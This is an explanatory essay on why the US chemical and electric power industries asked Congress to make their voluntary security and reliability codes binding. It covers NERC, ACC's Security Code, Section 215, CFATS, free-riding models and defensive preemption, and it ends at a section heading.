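# Why regulated industries lobbied for binding security rules over their own voluntary codes

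## The voluntary codes and the laws that replaced them

Until 2005 no federal regulator could enforce reliability rules on the US power grid, and until 2006 most chemical plants had no federal security rules to meet. Both industries relied on voluntary codes, which an industry body set for its own members. No law punished a firm for breaking a code or for staying out of it. The large chemical manufacturers followed a security code from their trade association, the American Chemistry Council (ACC). Utilities followed operating rules from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a nonprofit that the industry had set up in 1968. Congress then passed mandates, meaning rules that bind every covered firm by law and carry penalties.

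Both industry bodies had asked for binding rules. In *Chemical Facility Security*, Durbin (2005), ACC's head of security, told a Senate committee in July 2005 that member companies had spent over $2 billion on security since September 11, 2001, and that a former homeland security secretary had called their code a "model program." Durbin also asked Congress to let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set standards, inspect plants and take action against violators. NERC's general counsel had made a similar request four years earlier. In *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook*, Cook (2001) told senators that the voluntary system had worked "very well" for more than thirty years and that NERC now wanted Congress to replace it with enforceable rules. These requests were unusual because a trade body that is proud of its code would normally cite it as a reason not to regulate.

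### The chemical industry's Security Code

ACC already ran a program called Responsible Care, a set of principles and management systems for safety, health and environmental performance. After the September 11 attacks its board added security. ACC issued guidelines that autumn, and in June 2002 the board adopted the Responsible Care Security Code. As Durbin described it, a member company had to take four steps:

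1. Sort its sites into four tiers by degree of risk.
2. Assess each site's vulnerabilities, using methods from Sandia National Laboratories or from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering society's program.
3. Put security measures in place in proportion to the risk. Here the company had to consider inherently safer technology, which means changing a chemical process to remove or reduce the hazard instead of guarding it.
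4. Have outsiders whom the local community trusted, such as firefighters or police, verify that the physical measures were in place.

The code also covered computer security and the movement of chemicals between suppliers and customers. By mid-2005, according to Durbin, all 2,040 member facilities had finished their vulnerability assessments and nearly all had finished the verification.

The obligation applied only to ACC's 128 member companies and the carriers, warehouses and other firms that had joined Responsible Care as partners, not to manufacturers outside the association. The four steps did not make any outsider responsible for judging whether a plant's measures were good enough. The police officer or fire chief in step four confirmed only that the company had done what it planned to do.

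The completion figures come from ACC's own testimony, in which it asked Congress to give it credit. The outside evidence that Durbin cited was favorable but limited. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, visited ten chemical facilities, and all ten "reported making significant progress" on the code. Durbin also quoted an earlier GAO report for its praise of the industry, but that report's title described the extent of security preparedness at chemical facilities as "unknown."

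Some ACC members already had a federal inspector by then. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which ACC had supported, put roughly 240 chemical plants in and around ports under the Coast Guard, which accepted ACC's Security Code as one way to comply. ACC's lobbyists therefore had experience with a federal mandate when they asked for a wider one in 2005.

### NERC's rules and the limits of peer pressure

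The grid's rules grew out of the risk that trouble in one place could spread a long way. Cook explained that each of North America's three large interconnected grids works as a single machine, with power flowing over every line according to the laws of physics. One of the western blackouts of 1996 started when a tree touched a power line in Idaho, then spread to San Francisco and Los Angeles and shut down a nuclear plant. NERC's central operating rule was that the grid must always be able to lose its largest line or generator and stay stable. Other rules set the tests that planned transmission systems had to pass, but did not specify how many lines or power plants to build.

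Utilities had written voluntary operating guides since 1962 through the informal North American Power Systems Interconnection Committee. In November 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the Northeast and Ontario, and a bill followed in Congress that would have given the Federal Power Commission a central role in reliability. In response, the industry created the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which became a "Corporation" in 2007. The bill did not pass, and NERC's voluntary system took the place of a mandate.

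NERC took over the operating guides in 1980 and in 1987 rewrote them as "policies" that separated what a utility "shall do" from what it "should do," according to its own timeline, *Milestones*. Neither term was legally binding. PJM's *NERC and Reliability* (2017), a summary from a regional grid operator, lists reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest as what held the system together. Cook named only peer pressure, calling it "the only means available to achieving compliance."

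This had begun to worry NERC's leaders well before 2001. Its board first said in 1992 that conformance should be mandatory. In January 1997 the board voted to require compliance from its regional councils, which until then had promised only their "best efforts," because peer pressure "will not be sufficient," as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997) reported. The vote could not create legal authority. After the 1996 blackouts, some western utilities went further and signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, but these agreements were also voluntary.

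Cook explained that federal and state policy was opening electricity to competition, companies that had once cooperated were now rivals, and NERC was seeing more violations and more serious ones. In 1997, two expert panels, one that NERC convened and one from the Department of Energy, had called for Congress to authorize a self-regulatory organization, which is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's oversight. The model came from the securities business, where stock exchanges and the National Association of Securities Dealers already disciplined their own members while a federal commission oversaw them.

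NERC's board approved draft legislation in February 1999, and several bills in Congress included versions of it, but none became law. On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and caused about $10 billion in losses. Investigators found that violations of NERC's rules had contributed directly to it, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). First and Faugust, lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, credit the blackout with creating the political momentum that the bill had lacked. The blackout explains why Congress finally acted, but not why the industry asked it to, since NERC had been asking for about six years by then.

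### How far the grid is a security case

The electric industry campaigned for reliability rules, and most of its campaign had little to do with deliberate attack. In his testimony, Cook used "security" to mean the grid's ability to withstand sudden disturbances "such as electric short circuits." The dangers he described were congestion, overloaded lines and companies that broke the rules to save money. He testified in June 2001, before the September 11 attacks. When senators later asked about terrorism, NERC said that planning, coordination and cooperation had already prepared the industry for "catastrophic events."

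Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, defines a "reliability standard" to include "cybersecurity protection." Because security entered the law as part of reliability, the grid case is good evidence on why an industry might want its own rules made binding, but weaker evidence than the chemical case on why it might want security rules in particular.

### From codes to enforceable rules

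The grid dates below come from NERC's timeline and, for 2008, from FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The dates for the chemical laws come from Shea and Tatelman's *Chemical Facility Security* (2007), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1968 | The electric industry establishes NERC |
| June 2002 | ACC's board adopts the Security Code |
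| August 2003 | Blackout across the Northeast, the Midwest and Ontario |
| August 8, 2005 | The Energy Policy Act adds Section 215 to the Federal Power Act |
| October 4, 2006 | Section 550 of a DHS spending act authorizes chemical security rules |
| April 9, 2007 | DHS issues those rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in force from June 8 |
| June 18, 2007 | NERC's first 83 mandatory standards become enforceable |
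| January 18, 2008 | FERC approves the first eight mandatory cybersecurity standards |

### What Section 215 lets FERC do

Section 215 splits the work between a private body and a public one. FERC certifies a single "electric reliability organization," and in July 2006 it chose NERC. NERC drafts the standards, industry sectors vote on them, and NERC files them with FERC. FERC may approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It may also send a standard back or order NERC to produce one on a specific matter, but the section gives it no power to write one itself. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition.

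All users, owners and operators of the high-voltage system outside Alaska and Hawaii must comply. This coverage is much wider than FERC's earlier jurisdiction, which Cook had told the Senate left out about a third of US transmission facilities, including those of city utilities and rural cooperatives. Regional bodies now do most of the auditing for NERC, and the number of registered companies has usually been between 1,200 and 1,400.

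NERC may fine a violator after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine takes effect no sooner than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, which can uphold, change or cancel it. FERC can also impose penalties directly. The maximum was about $1 million a day in 2007, and First and Faugust put the inflation-adjusted maximum for 2025 at $1,584,648 per violation per day. Neither body may order a company to build new lines or power plants. States may still regulate reliability as long as their actions are not inconsistent with a federal standard.

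Cybersecurity went through the same change a little later than the rest. An earlier NERC cyber standard, Urgent Action 1200, applied only on a voluntary basis until June 2006 (FERC, 2008). The eight standards that replaced it contained 160 requirements, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)* by Binder (2008), a FERC official. They included identifying the computer systems that the grid depends on, controlling access to them and training staff. Security Today's *FERC Approves New Reliability Standards For Cyber Security* (2008) reported that FERC's chairman called them the first mandatory and enforceable cybersecurity standards for the US bulk power system.

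### What Section 550 and CFATS let DHS do

The chemical law is far shorter. In an account sympathetic to the industry, James Conrad writes in The Federal Lawyer (2008) that Congress settled on "a page and a half of text" in a spending bill after five years of stalemate. Section 550 required DHS to issue rules within six months for plants that present "high levels of security risk." It exempted ports, water and wastewater plants, and nuclear facilities, among others.

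Under CFATS, a plant that held more than a threshold amount of any of about 335 listed chemicals filled in an online screening form. About 30,000 facilities had done so by January 2008. After screening, DHS decided which plants were high-risk and placed each of those in one of four tiers. A high-risk plant had to send DHS a vulnerability assessment and then a site security plan. DHS reviewed both, inspected the plant, and approved the plan if the plant met it.

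The sequence of tiers, assessment, measures and verification resembled the one in ACC's code. But a federal department now had to approve the plan itself, and a plant could no longer avoid the process by leaving a trade association.

DHS judged the plans against 19 performance standards. A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. For example, a plant must deter and delay intruders but may choose its own mix of fences, guards and cameras. In Section 550 (*Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*), Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure." Conrad points out that DHS therefore could not require inherently safer technology. The department could also accept a private security program in place of its own if the program met the federal standards,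 so ACC's code could qualify.

DHS could not penalize a plant until it had explained the plant's failings in writing, offered a consultation and set a deadline. A plant that then disobeyed the order faced a fine of up to $25,000 per violation, and DHS could shut it down until it complied. The statute gave private citizens no right to sue a plant for breaking the rules, and it shielded security plans from public disclosure. The program was also short of staff in its first years. In mid-2008 DHS had fewer than 40 field inspectors, all on loan from another agency, for the 5,000 to 8,000 plants it expected to regulate.

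Section 550 was due to expire after three years. It instead lasted until an act of December 2014 replaced it, and the authority under that act ended on July 27, 2023, according to the legal notes in CustomsMobile's *Termination of Section*.

### Four possible reasons for asking

Durbin and Cook both gave public-spirited reasons. Durbin said the nation would not be safe until every chemical plant that needed protection had taken steps equivalent to those of ACC's members, and Cook warned that competition would wear down a system built on cooperation. Both may have been sincere, but they could also have had commercial motives, and there are four possible ones in the record.

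One explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from other firms' spending on security or reputation without sharing the cost. On this account, companies that had joined the voluntary codes wanted a mandate so that competitors who hadn't joined would have to pay too.

The industries may also have backed a federal rule they could accept in order to head off a spread of state laws and stricter bills in Congress. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Field preemption displaces all state law on a subject, while conflict preemption, as under Section 215, displaces only state laws that clash with federal law.

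The industries may also have wanted legal and financial protection. A mandate can give a firm liability cover, meaning any legal protection it gains from a rule, such as immunity, a bar on private suits or a presumption that a firm in compliance has acted lawfully. A mandate can also help a regulated utility justify passing its costs on to customers.

The last explanation is that an industry that asks for rules gets to shape them. This is most obvious when the industry's own organization drafts the standards, as NERC does.

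Durbin's testimony can support several of these explanations at once. Durbin asked for obligations on companies outside ACC, a national program instead of a state "patchwork," secrecy for security information, and credit for work that ACC members had already done under their own code.

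## The case that mandates stop competitors from free-riding

A company that stays out of a voluntary code can free-ride on the code's members and use the money it saves to undercut them, so the members have a commercial reason to want a law that covers everyone. The chemical and electric industries both made some version of this argument, but NERC, representing the electric industry, had much better evidence for it than ACC, representing the chemical industry.

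### What ACC's members spent and who stayed outside

The $2 billion that ACC's members had spent on security by July 2005 comes to roughly $1 million for each of their 2,040 facilities. Durbin told a House subcommittee that the total had reached nearly $3 billion by June 2006 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *H.R. 5695, Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006*, 2007). Durbin called the spending "at-risk," presumably because the companies had no assurance that a later law would credit them for it.

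These companies made most of the country's chemicals but owned few of the sites that held dangerous ones. Durbin put their share at about 90 percent of basic industrial chemicals in 2005, and a year later at nearly 85 percent of all US chemical production. Yet GAO had reported in March 2003 that they owned or operated only about 1,000, or 7 percent, of the roughly 15,000 facilities that handled large quantities of hazardous chemicals. GAO counted the facilities that had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency because an accidental release there could do serious harm. *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005), in the trade magazine ISHN, quotes a USA Today article by ACC's president, Jack Gerard, who wrote that members were "a minority of the facilities engaged in the chemistry business."

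Durbin granted that many companies outside ACC had taken comparable steps, but he cited an estimate by Robert Stephan, the acting under secretary at DHS, that about 20 percent of high-risk facilities had not. That estimate is hard to assess. In 2003 GAO found that no federal agency was tracking which security measures the industry had adopted, and GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006) still called the extent of companies' efforts "unclear."

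ACC was reluctant to say that the holdouts were hurting its members' business. Durbin used the phrase "a level playing field" in his 2005 testimony, but he was quoting another witness, Richard Falkenrath, who thought ACC's companies deserved one. ISHN gave the level playing field as ACC's first reason for wanting a law. In 2006 Representative Loretta Sanchez suggested to Durbin that some of ACC's companies had acted while others had not, and that they would prefer a common standard "so they are not at a cost disadvantage." Durbin replied that all of ACC's companies had made the investments. He then gave other reasons for a national standard, saying that the industry was critical infrastructure and that the states might produce a patchwork of rules. He said the entire sector should take the same kinds of steps as ACC's members, but he never gave cost as the reason. This reluctance is weak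 evidence about ACC's motives, because a lobbyist has obvious grounds for not volunteering a commercial one.

A bigger problem for the argument is that most of the 93 percent of sites outside ACC did not compete with its members. They included water treatment plants, paper mills, refineries and fertilizer facilities, and Durbin himself said that most facilities in the sector use or store chemicals rather than make them. A city waterworks that skimps on fences takes no sales from a chemical manufacturer, and may well be one of its customers. The competitors were the companies that made the remaining 10 to 15 percent of output, and some of them already had their own code. According to GAO, two other trade associations, one for makers of specialty chemicals and one for distributors, also required members to assess their plants, fix weaknesses and have an outsider verify the work.

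The cost was also not very large for the industry as a whole. Two billion dollars over almost four years is about $500 million a year, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the $460 billion that Durbin gave as the sector's sales. The share would be somewhat higher for ACC's members alone, because the sales total includes other companies. Industry officials also told GAO that security costs weighed more heavily on small firms. Still, a company that spent nothing on security could not have used the savings to cut its prices by much.

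A comparison with the oil refiners gives the free-riding account some support. Their trade body, the National Petrochemical and Refiners Association, told the same House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that its members had also strengthened security without waiting for regulation, but it did not advocate legislation. Virtually every US refiner and petrochemical manufacturer was a member, so it had few outsiders to complain about, whereas ACC had thousands. One would expect this difference if trade bodies ask for mandates to cover companies that their codes miss. But this is only one comparison, and the refiners also had less to gain from a new law because the Coast Guard already regulated a majority of their plants.

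### How competition weakened the grid's voluntary rules

Utilities cooperated more easily when they did not compete. One company usually ran everything in its area, from the power plants to the lines that reached customers. In the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1997), a Department of Energy task force explained that utilities under those conditions could recover their reliability spending through their rates. Peer pressure and reciprocity were generally enough to keep them in compliance with the voluntary system. The task force judged this arrangement "clearly unsustainable" in a competitive industry.

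Restructuring turned partners into rivals and brought in more companies doing many more deals. Transactions between regions rose from 25,000 in 1995 to 2 million in 2000, according to Edison Electric Institute figures reported in *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* (Thomas, 2001). Peer pressure depends on companies knowing what their peers are doing, which is harder with so many transactions to monitor.

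Utilities also found it harder to recover their reliability costs. Cook told senators in 2001 that the old rate mechanisms for doing so had either gone or become inadequate. *NERC board to consider penalties for reliability violators* (Thomas, 2001) reported that many utilities were under rate caps and freezes, which sometimes left NERC itself short of money for projects. A utility under a cap could not raise its prices to cover the extra cost of following reliability rules, so that cost came out of its profits. Congress later addressed the recovery of these costs in the 2005 act.

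Some companies had not followed the rules. Cook testified that certain firms had made "the economic judgment" that breaking them cost less than obeying. In the summer of 2000, operators had left equipment loaded above its known security limits for extended periods, which let more power through but risked a major grid failure. Other companies had been "leaning on" the grid, or taking power from it improperly. All the generators in an interconnection are linked, so when one company supplies too little, the others' machines automatically work harder to make up the difference. Cook compared this to one rider on a tandem bicycle who stops pedaling.

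NERC gave the Department of Energy a similar list in early 2001, including unreported use of the grid and refusals to cut back scheduled transactions when the regional security coordinators asked. When a line is overloaded, somebody has to give up a sale to relieve it. A company that refuses keeps its sale and still benefits from a stable grid, as long as others comply. NERC's spokeswoman, Ellen Vancko, said people had "an economic incentive not to follow the rules."

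Cook did not name any of the offenders or say how much they had saved. His claim that violations were rising is also hard to reconcile with NERC's own count for 2000. Less than six months before he testified, NERC reported 681 violations for that year, which it called a "marked" improvement over 1999, and put overall compliance at about 90 percent, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says* (2001). Violations may have become fewer but more serious, and NERC did warn at the time of shortcomings that posed "a significant risk to reliability."

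Other evidence is more favorable to NERC. David Sokol, the head of MidAmerican Energy Holdings, which owned utilities that would have to obey any new rules, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2001 that voluntary compliance was "not a viable long-term system" as markets became more competitive. The rules became binding in 2007. Cook said in October 2008, at an event published as the Energy Bar Association's *Discussion Regarding the NERC and Regional Entity Hearing and Appeal Processes* (2008), that about 1,400 alleged violations were being processed after sixteen months. Another speaker said that companies had reported most violations themselves. This shows that breaches were common, but not how many companies committed them to save money rather than by accident or through poor paperwork.

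### A model of interdependent security

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal worked out the theory behind this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as their main example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline with poor screening. Because each company's safety depends partly on what the others do, so does the value of its own precautions.

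In the simplest version there are two identical firms, and each decides whether to pay for protection. Four quantities matter:

- c is the cost of protection.
- L is the loss if disaster strikes.
- p is the chance that an unprotected firm suffers the loss through its own lapse.
- q is the chance that an unprotected firm's lapse brings the loss down on the other firm.

Protection removes the danger that starts at home but does nothing about the danger that comes from next door. A firm can suffer the loss only once. Its expected cost is then:

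| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | c | c + qL |
| This firm does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The term (1 − p) appears because the neighbor's lapse matters only if the firm's own lapse has not already caused the loss.

If the other firm invests, this firm should invest whenever c is less than pL. If the other firm does not, this firm's expected cost is c + qL if it invests and pL + (1 − p)qL if it doesn't, so it should invest only when c is less than p(1 − q)L. The second threshold is lower because the firm may pay for protection and still suffer the loss through the other firm.

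Suppose the loss is $100 million, p is 20 percent and q is 10 percent. A firm will pay up to $20 million for protection if the other firm invests, but only up to $18 million if it doesn't. The next table shows one firm's expected cost, in millions of dollars, for two prices of protection.

| | Protection costs $19 million | Protection costs $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms invest | 19 | 24 |
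| Only this firm invests | 29 | 34 |
| Only the other firm invests | 20 | 20 |
| Neither invests | 28 | 28 |

At $19 million, each firm invests only if it expects the other to. If the other firm invests, investing costs $19 million and not investing costs $20 million. If the other firm does not invest, investing costs $29 million and not investing costs $28 million. The two firms can therefore get stuck paying $28 million each when both could invest and pay $19 million. A mandate would then save each of them $9 million, and neither would want to break it, because each would know that the other had to comply. In principle, a sufficiently believable promise to invest would have the same effect, so a trade association with a good code might not need a law.

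At $24 million a promise is no longer enough. A firm whose neighbor invests can save $4 million by not investing itself. Both firms reason this way, neither invests, and each ends up with an expected cost of $28 million, although they would both have been better off paying the $24 million. These firms would support a mandate and then be tempted to cheat on it, so the mandate needs penalties large enough to wipe out the $4 million saving. (Above $28 million even a well-enforced mandate would cost the firms more than it saved them.)

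Cook's testimony fits the $24 million case better than the $19 million one. The companies he described had worked out that they did better by breaking the rules; they weren't waiting for reassurance that others would follow them. The model also helps explain the timing. A utility that can pass the cost of reliability on to its customers faces a c close to zero and will follow the rules whatever its neighbors do. Competition and rate caps pushed that cost back onto the companies, and for some it evidently rose past the point where compliance paid.

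The model leaves out differences in firms' size and exposure, so a rule that helps both firms in the example could hurt a small company that pays more for protection or has less to lose. It also treats security as all or nothing, whereas a real company can buy some of the protection and tell its trade association that it bought all of it.

### Whether members free-rode on the chemical code

A company might also join a code for its reputation and then do very little. That possibility matters for ACC, which argued publicly that the laggards were outside the association. Researchers have tested for this behavior in Responsible Care, the broader ACC program that included the Security Code, but they studied its environmental and safety parts, mostly in the years before 2002.

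The best-known of these studies is Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report the chemicals they release each year. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after the program started they improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit sanctions, which let poor performers benefit from the program's reputation.

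Companies with intractable pollution problems may have been the most eager to join, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence about the program's effect. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used the characteristics of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join, then used that prediction to estimate membership's effect on the plant's pollution. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that conditions at a company's other plants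 affect pollution at this one only through membership, which is debatable when the same managers run all of them.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that companies kept the promises that served their own interests. Air pollution mostly harms other people, whereas an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers.

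A terrorist attack on a chemical plant is more like an explosion than a slow release of pollutants, so the pollution results probably overstate how much ACC's members would have shirked on security. The Security Code also required outside verification. Members may still have shirked, since an attack could kill far more people outside the fence than inside it, and a company would not bear the whole of that loss. If they did, a mandate would have forced them to comply along with non-members. The companies that took the code seriously would have gained from that, while those that were shirking had reason to prefer the voluntary code. ACC testified on behalf of all 128 companies, and its testimony gives no sign of such a split.

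### Why contracts were an incomplete answer

Companies that want to bind one another can sign a contract. NERC tried this while its bill was stuck in Congress. When Thomas described the plan in April 2001, NERC had just replaced a 47-member board, which included the owners of transmission lines, with ten independent members. The regional councils would sign contracts with NERC to enforce its standards and, for the first time, impose financial penalties. Each council would then try to persuade the utilities and generators in its region to sign agreements accepting those penalties. Courts could enforce the agreements once companies had signed.

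Seven of the ten councils had signed or agreed to sign. The southeastern council had reportedly voted against it, and utility commissions in several mid-Atlantic states wanted a way to opt out of standards that they thought wrong for their region. The second step, in which companies would sign with their councils, was weaker because it had no deadline and nobody could do anything if a company declined.

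NERC had copied the idea from the western utilities' agreements to pay fines. The Western Systems Coordinating Council's *Reliability Management System Agreement* (1999) was a standard form for the regional council to sign with each transmission operator under FERC's jurisdiction. The scheme was still running when the federal rules arrived, which suggests that participants found it tolerable. But although all the council's members recognized its reliability criteria, the criteria were binding only on those that had signed, as FERC noted in its *RR07-11-000 Adjudicatory Order*.

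The two-firm example shows why this gap is serious. Suppose protection costs each firm $24 million and one firm has already signed a contract to buy it. The other will pay $24 million if it signs too, but has an expected cost of only $20 million if it stays out. The two firms could agree that the contract takes effect only when both have signed. If either refused, each would face an expected cost of $28 million, so both should sign. This doesn't work with hundreds of companies, because any one of them can block a contract that needs every signature, while a contract that takes effect without the holdouts rewards them for staying out.

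There was also a risk that the contracts would cover only the easy rules. Ron Greenhalgh, the chief engineer of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, was optimistic about the plan. He thought contracts would be more flexible than a statute and would suit Canadian companies, which were outside FERC's jurisdiction. But he expected NERC to start with uncontroversial technical standards that most operators already followed. This was a sensible way to collect signatures, and Greenhalgh thought those standards were the most important ones. Starting there would have done little, though, about companies that broke the more expensive rules to save money.

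As a fallback, Bill Richardson, the energy secretary under President Clinton, proposed asking FERC to set reliability standards with its existing powers. The Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC says reliability legislation still needed* reports that NERC's president, Michael Gent, called such measures "less effective" because so much of the grid lay outside FERC's jurisdiction. In early 2001 NERC told the Department of Energy that legislation was the "only effective" way to make companies accountable. NERC had a stake in the outcome, since the legislation it wanted would have put it or its successor in charge. But it was right about holdouts, because neither contracts nor FERC's existing powers could reach every company whose mistakes could bring down the grid.

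### A shared grid and separate plants

How far the free-riding argument applies depends on what the firms in an industry share. Electric utilities share a grid, so when one saves money by putting off tree trimming, people several states away may lose power. In his 2008 talk, Cook pointed out that tree contact with power lines had set off the 2003 Northeast blackout, both western blackouts of 1996, and the Italian blackout of September 2003. Even under the mandate, NERC counted sixteen contacts in 2007 with trees growing in the rights-of-way of lines that were carrying less than their normal load. By 2008, it had registered almost 1,900 entities that had to comply. Such broad coverage makes sense when any of the larger entities might start a failure that spreads to the rest.

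Chemical plants are not connected like this. A fire at a plant in Texas does not spread to a competitor's plant in New Jersey, so q in the model is close to zero. The two thresholds then become the same number, pL, and a company's decision no longer depends on what other companies do. It buys protection only if protection is worth the price. ACC's members behaved much as this version of the model would predict. They spent over $2 billion while, by Stephan's estimate, a fifth of high-risk sites did nothing. The Washington Post, in an editorial that Durbin quoted approvingly, observed that these companies had a financial interest in preventing their plants from being blown up.

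Security at one plant may even increase the risk to another, because an attacker who finds one site well guarded can look for an easier one. If that happens often, the companies outside the code were absorbing some of the risk that its members had pushed away, rather than free-riding on the members' spending. A mandate would then have improved the outsiders' safety more than the members'.

Chemical companies do share a reputation, along with the political trouble that follows when it suffers. If terrorists had attacked a poorly guarded plant owned by a company outside ACC, the public would probably not have distinguished that company from ACC's members. Congress might have imposed harsh rules on the whole industry, including the companies that had already spent millions on security. This is free-riding, because the outsiders would have benefited from a reputation that others had paid to protect.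 But it is much harder to measure than power flowing through an overloaded line, and much of the damage ACC's members had to fear from it would have come from legislators. They had reason to worry about harsh legislation even if no competitor saved money by neglecting security.

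## The case that federal rules headed off state laws and stricter bills

After September 11, senators proposed strict federal bills on chemical plant security and a few states began regulating plants on their own, so chemical companies could no longer count on avoiding mandates altogether. If some mandate was coming anyway, a moderate federal one might cost them the least, especially if it displaced state law.

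Some officials suspected that the chemical industry wanted federal rules to head off state laws. Michael Balboni, the New York state senator who wrote his state's chemical security law, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in June 2006 that companies had warned him that regulating them "on a State-by-State approach" would be "problematic." In a letter for the same hearing, Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey worried that the industry would use a vague clause in the federal bill "to delay or block state efforts."

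### Why a firm might ask for a federal rule

The theory behind this suspicion comes from work on air pollution law. In 1985 the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that inconsistent state rules could push an industry to lobby for a uniform federal one. In their view, the first significant federal air pollution laws came about partly because the automobile and soft coal industries faced the threat of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws and wanted federal standards that would preempt them. DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), called this "defensive preemption theory" and used it to explain why companies were starting to ask for federal climate rules.

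The same reasoning applies when the threat is a stricter federal bill. Suppose a company sees a 30 percent chance of a harsh rule that would cost it $40 million, and otherwise expects no rule. Its expected cost is $12 million. A mild federal rule that costs $10 million is worth supporting if it eliminates the risk of the harsh one. If the mild rule only cuts that risk to 10 percent, the company has a 90 percent chance of paying $10 million and a 10 percent chance of paying $40 million. Its expected cost is then $13 million, so it would do better to oppose both rules.

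A company that supports a federal rule to avoid stricter state laws cares a great deal about whether that rule is a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which leaves the risk of a harsher state rule.

State laws can hurt a company by being strict or by differing from one another. A carmaker sells the same model everywhere, so if states set different exhaust limits, it has to build several versions or design every car for the strictest state. A chemical plant stays in one state and has to satisfy only that state's rules, though an owner with plants in several states may have to learn several rulebooks. Differences between state laws alone should therefore bother a chemical company much less than a carmaker, at least where the rules are about fences and guards.

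State laws can lead other groups besides companies to seek federal legislation. DeShazo and Freeman point out that states and environmentalists may want federal minimum standards, either because pollution crosses state lines or because they fear that states will cut their standards to attract industry. Balboni made a similar argument about security. He said that even if New York did everything right, its residents would still live across the river from "two miles of very, very vulnerable facilities" in New Jersey. A federal law is more likely to pass when companies and these groups both want one for their own reasons, but they can be expected to fight over whether states may set stricter standards.

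Some scholars doubt that industry was behind the early federal laws. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older, heavily developed states gained a competitive advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. So even a federal law that follows a burst of state activity does not by itself show that companies wanted it for protection, and what they asked for is better evidence.

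### The hazard communication rule of 1983

The chemical industry had already faced one contest between state laws and a federal rule. O'Reilly, a law professor who took part in the negotiations, traces it in *Worker "Right to Know" in 30-Year Retrospect* (2007) to a California plant that made the pesticide DBCP. Workers there learned from one another that some of them could not conceive and others had had stillborn children. Their employer did not give them the information they asked for, and their union raised the issue nationally. Organized labor began to press for state laws that would make companies disclose the chemicals their workers handled.

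Oregon passed the first of these "right to know" laws in 1977, and about two dozen states eventually had one. The laws differed in what they required on labels and data sheets. Companies feared that disclosure would reveal secret formulas to foreign competitors, and they challenged the laws in court, arguing that federal law preempted them. O'Reilly writes that these challenges failed because there was no final federal standard.

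The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was slow to issue a federal rule on informing workers about hazardous chemicals. On January 16, 1981, it proposed requiring detailed labels on every container of hazardous chemicals in a workplace, including pipes. It withdrew the proposal four weeks later, after a change of administration, and published a new one in March 1982. The final rule, OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983), required chemical manufacturers and importers to assess the hazards of their products, and all manufacturing employers to inform their workers through labels, data sheets and training.

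The main chemical trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later ACC), supported a federal rule. It told OSHA that the hearings had "confirmed the need for an effective federal standard." The American Petroleum Institute and the National Association of Manufacturers also supported the rule. OSHA wrote much of it as performance standards so that companies with effective voluntary programs could keep them largely unchanged.

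Several states with their own disclosure laws challenged the rule in court, according to Quimbee's summary of *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter*. Under the federal workplace safety act, a "standard" expressly preempted state laws on the same subject unless the state had submitted its own plan for federal approval, but a recordkeeping "regulation" did not. The states, whose requirements were stricter than OSHA's in some respects, argued that the rule was a regulation.

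Representatives of the chemical and fragrance industries sued New Jersey officials to stop them from enforcing the state's Right to Know Act. The lawsuit is better evidence that industry wanted preemption than its comments to OSHA are, because in the comments OSHA quoted on the need for a rule, companies and associations wrote about workers' safety and not about state laws.

This episode fits defensive preemption theory well. About two dozen states had acted, their rules varied, and the industry had failed to block them by other means. Labels also travel with the product, so a manufacturer that shipped solvent to twenty states could have faced twenty sets of labeling rules. The episode is a less exact precedent for plant security, because a security plan stays at the plant and far fewer states had acted.

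### The Corzine bill and its successors

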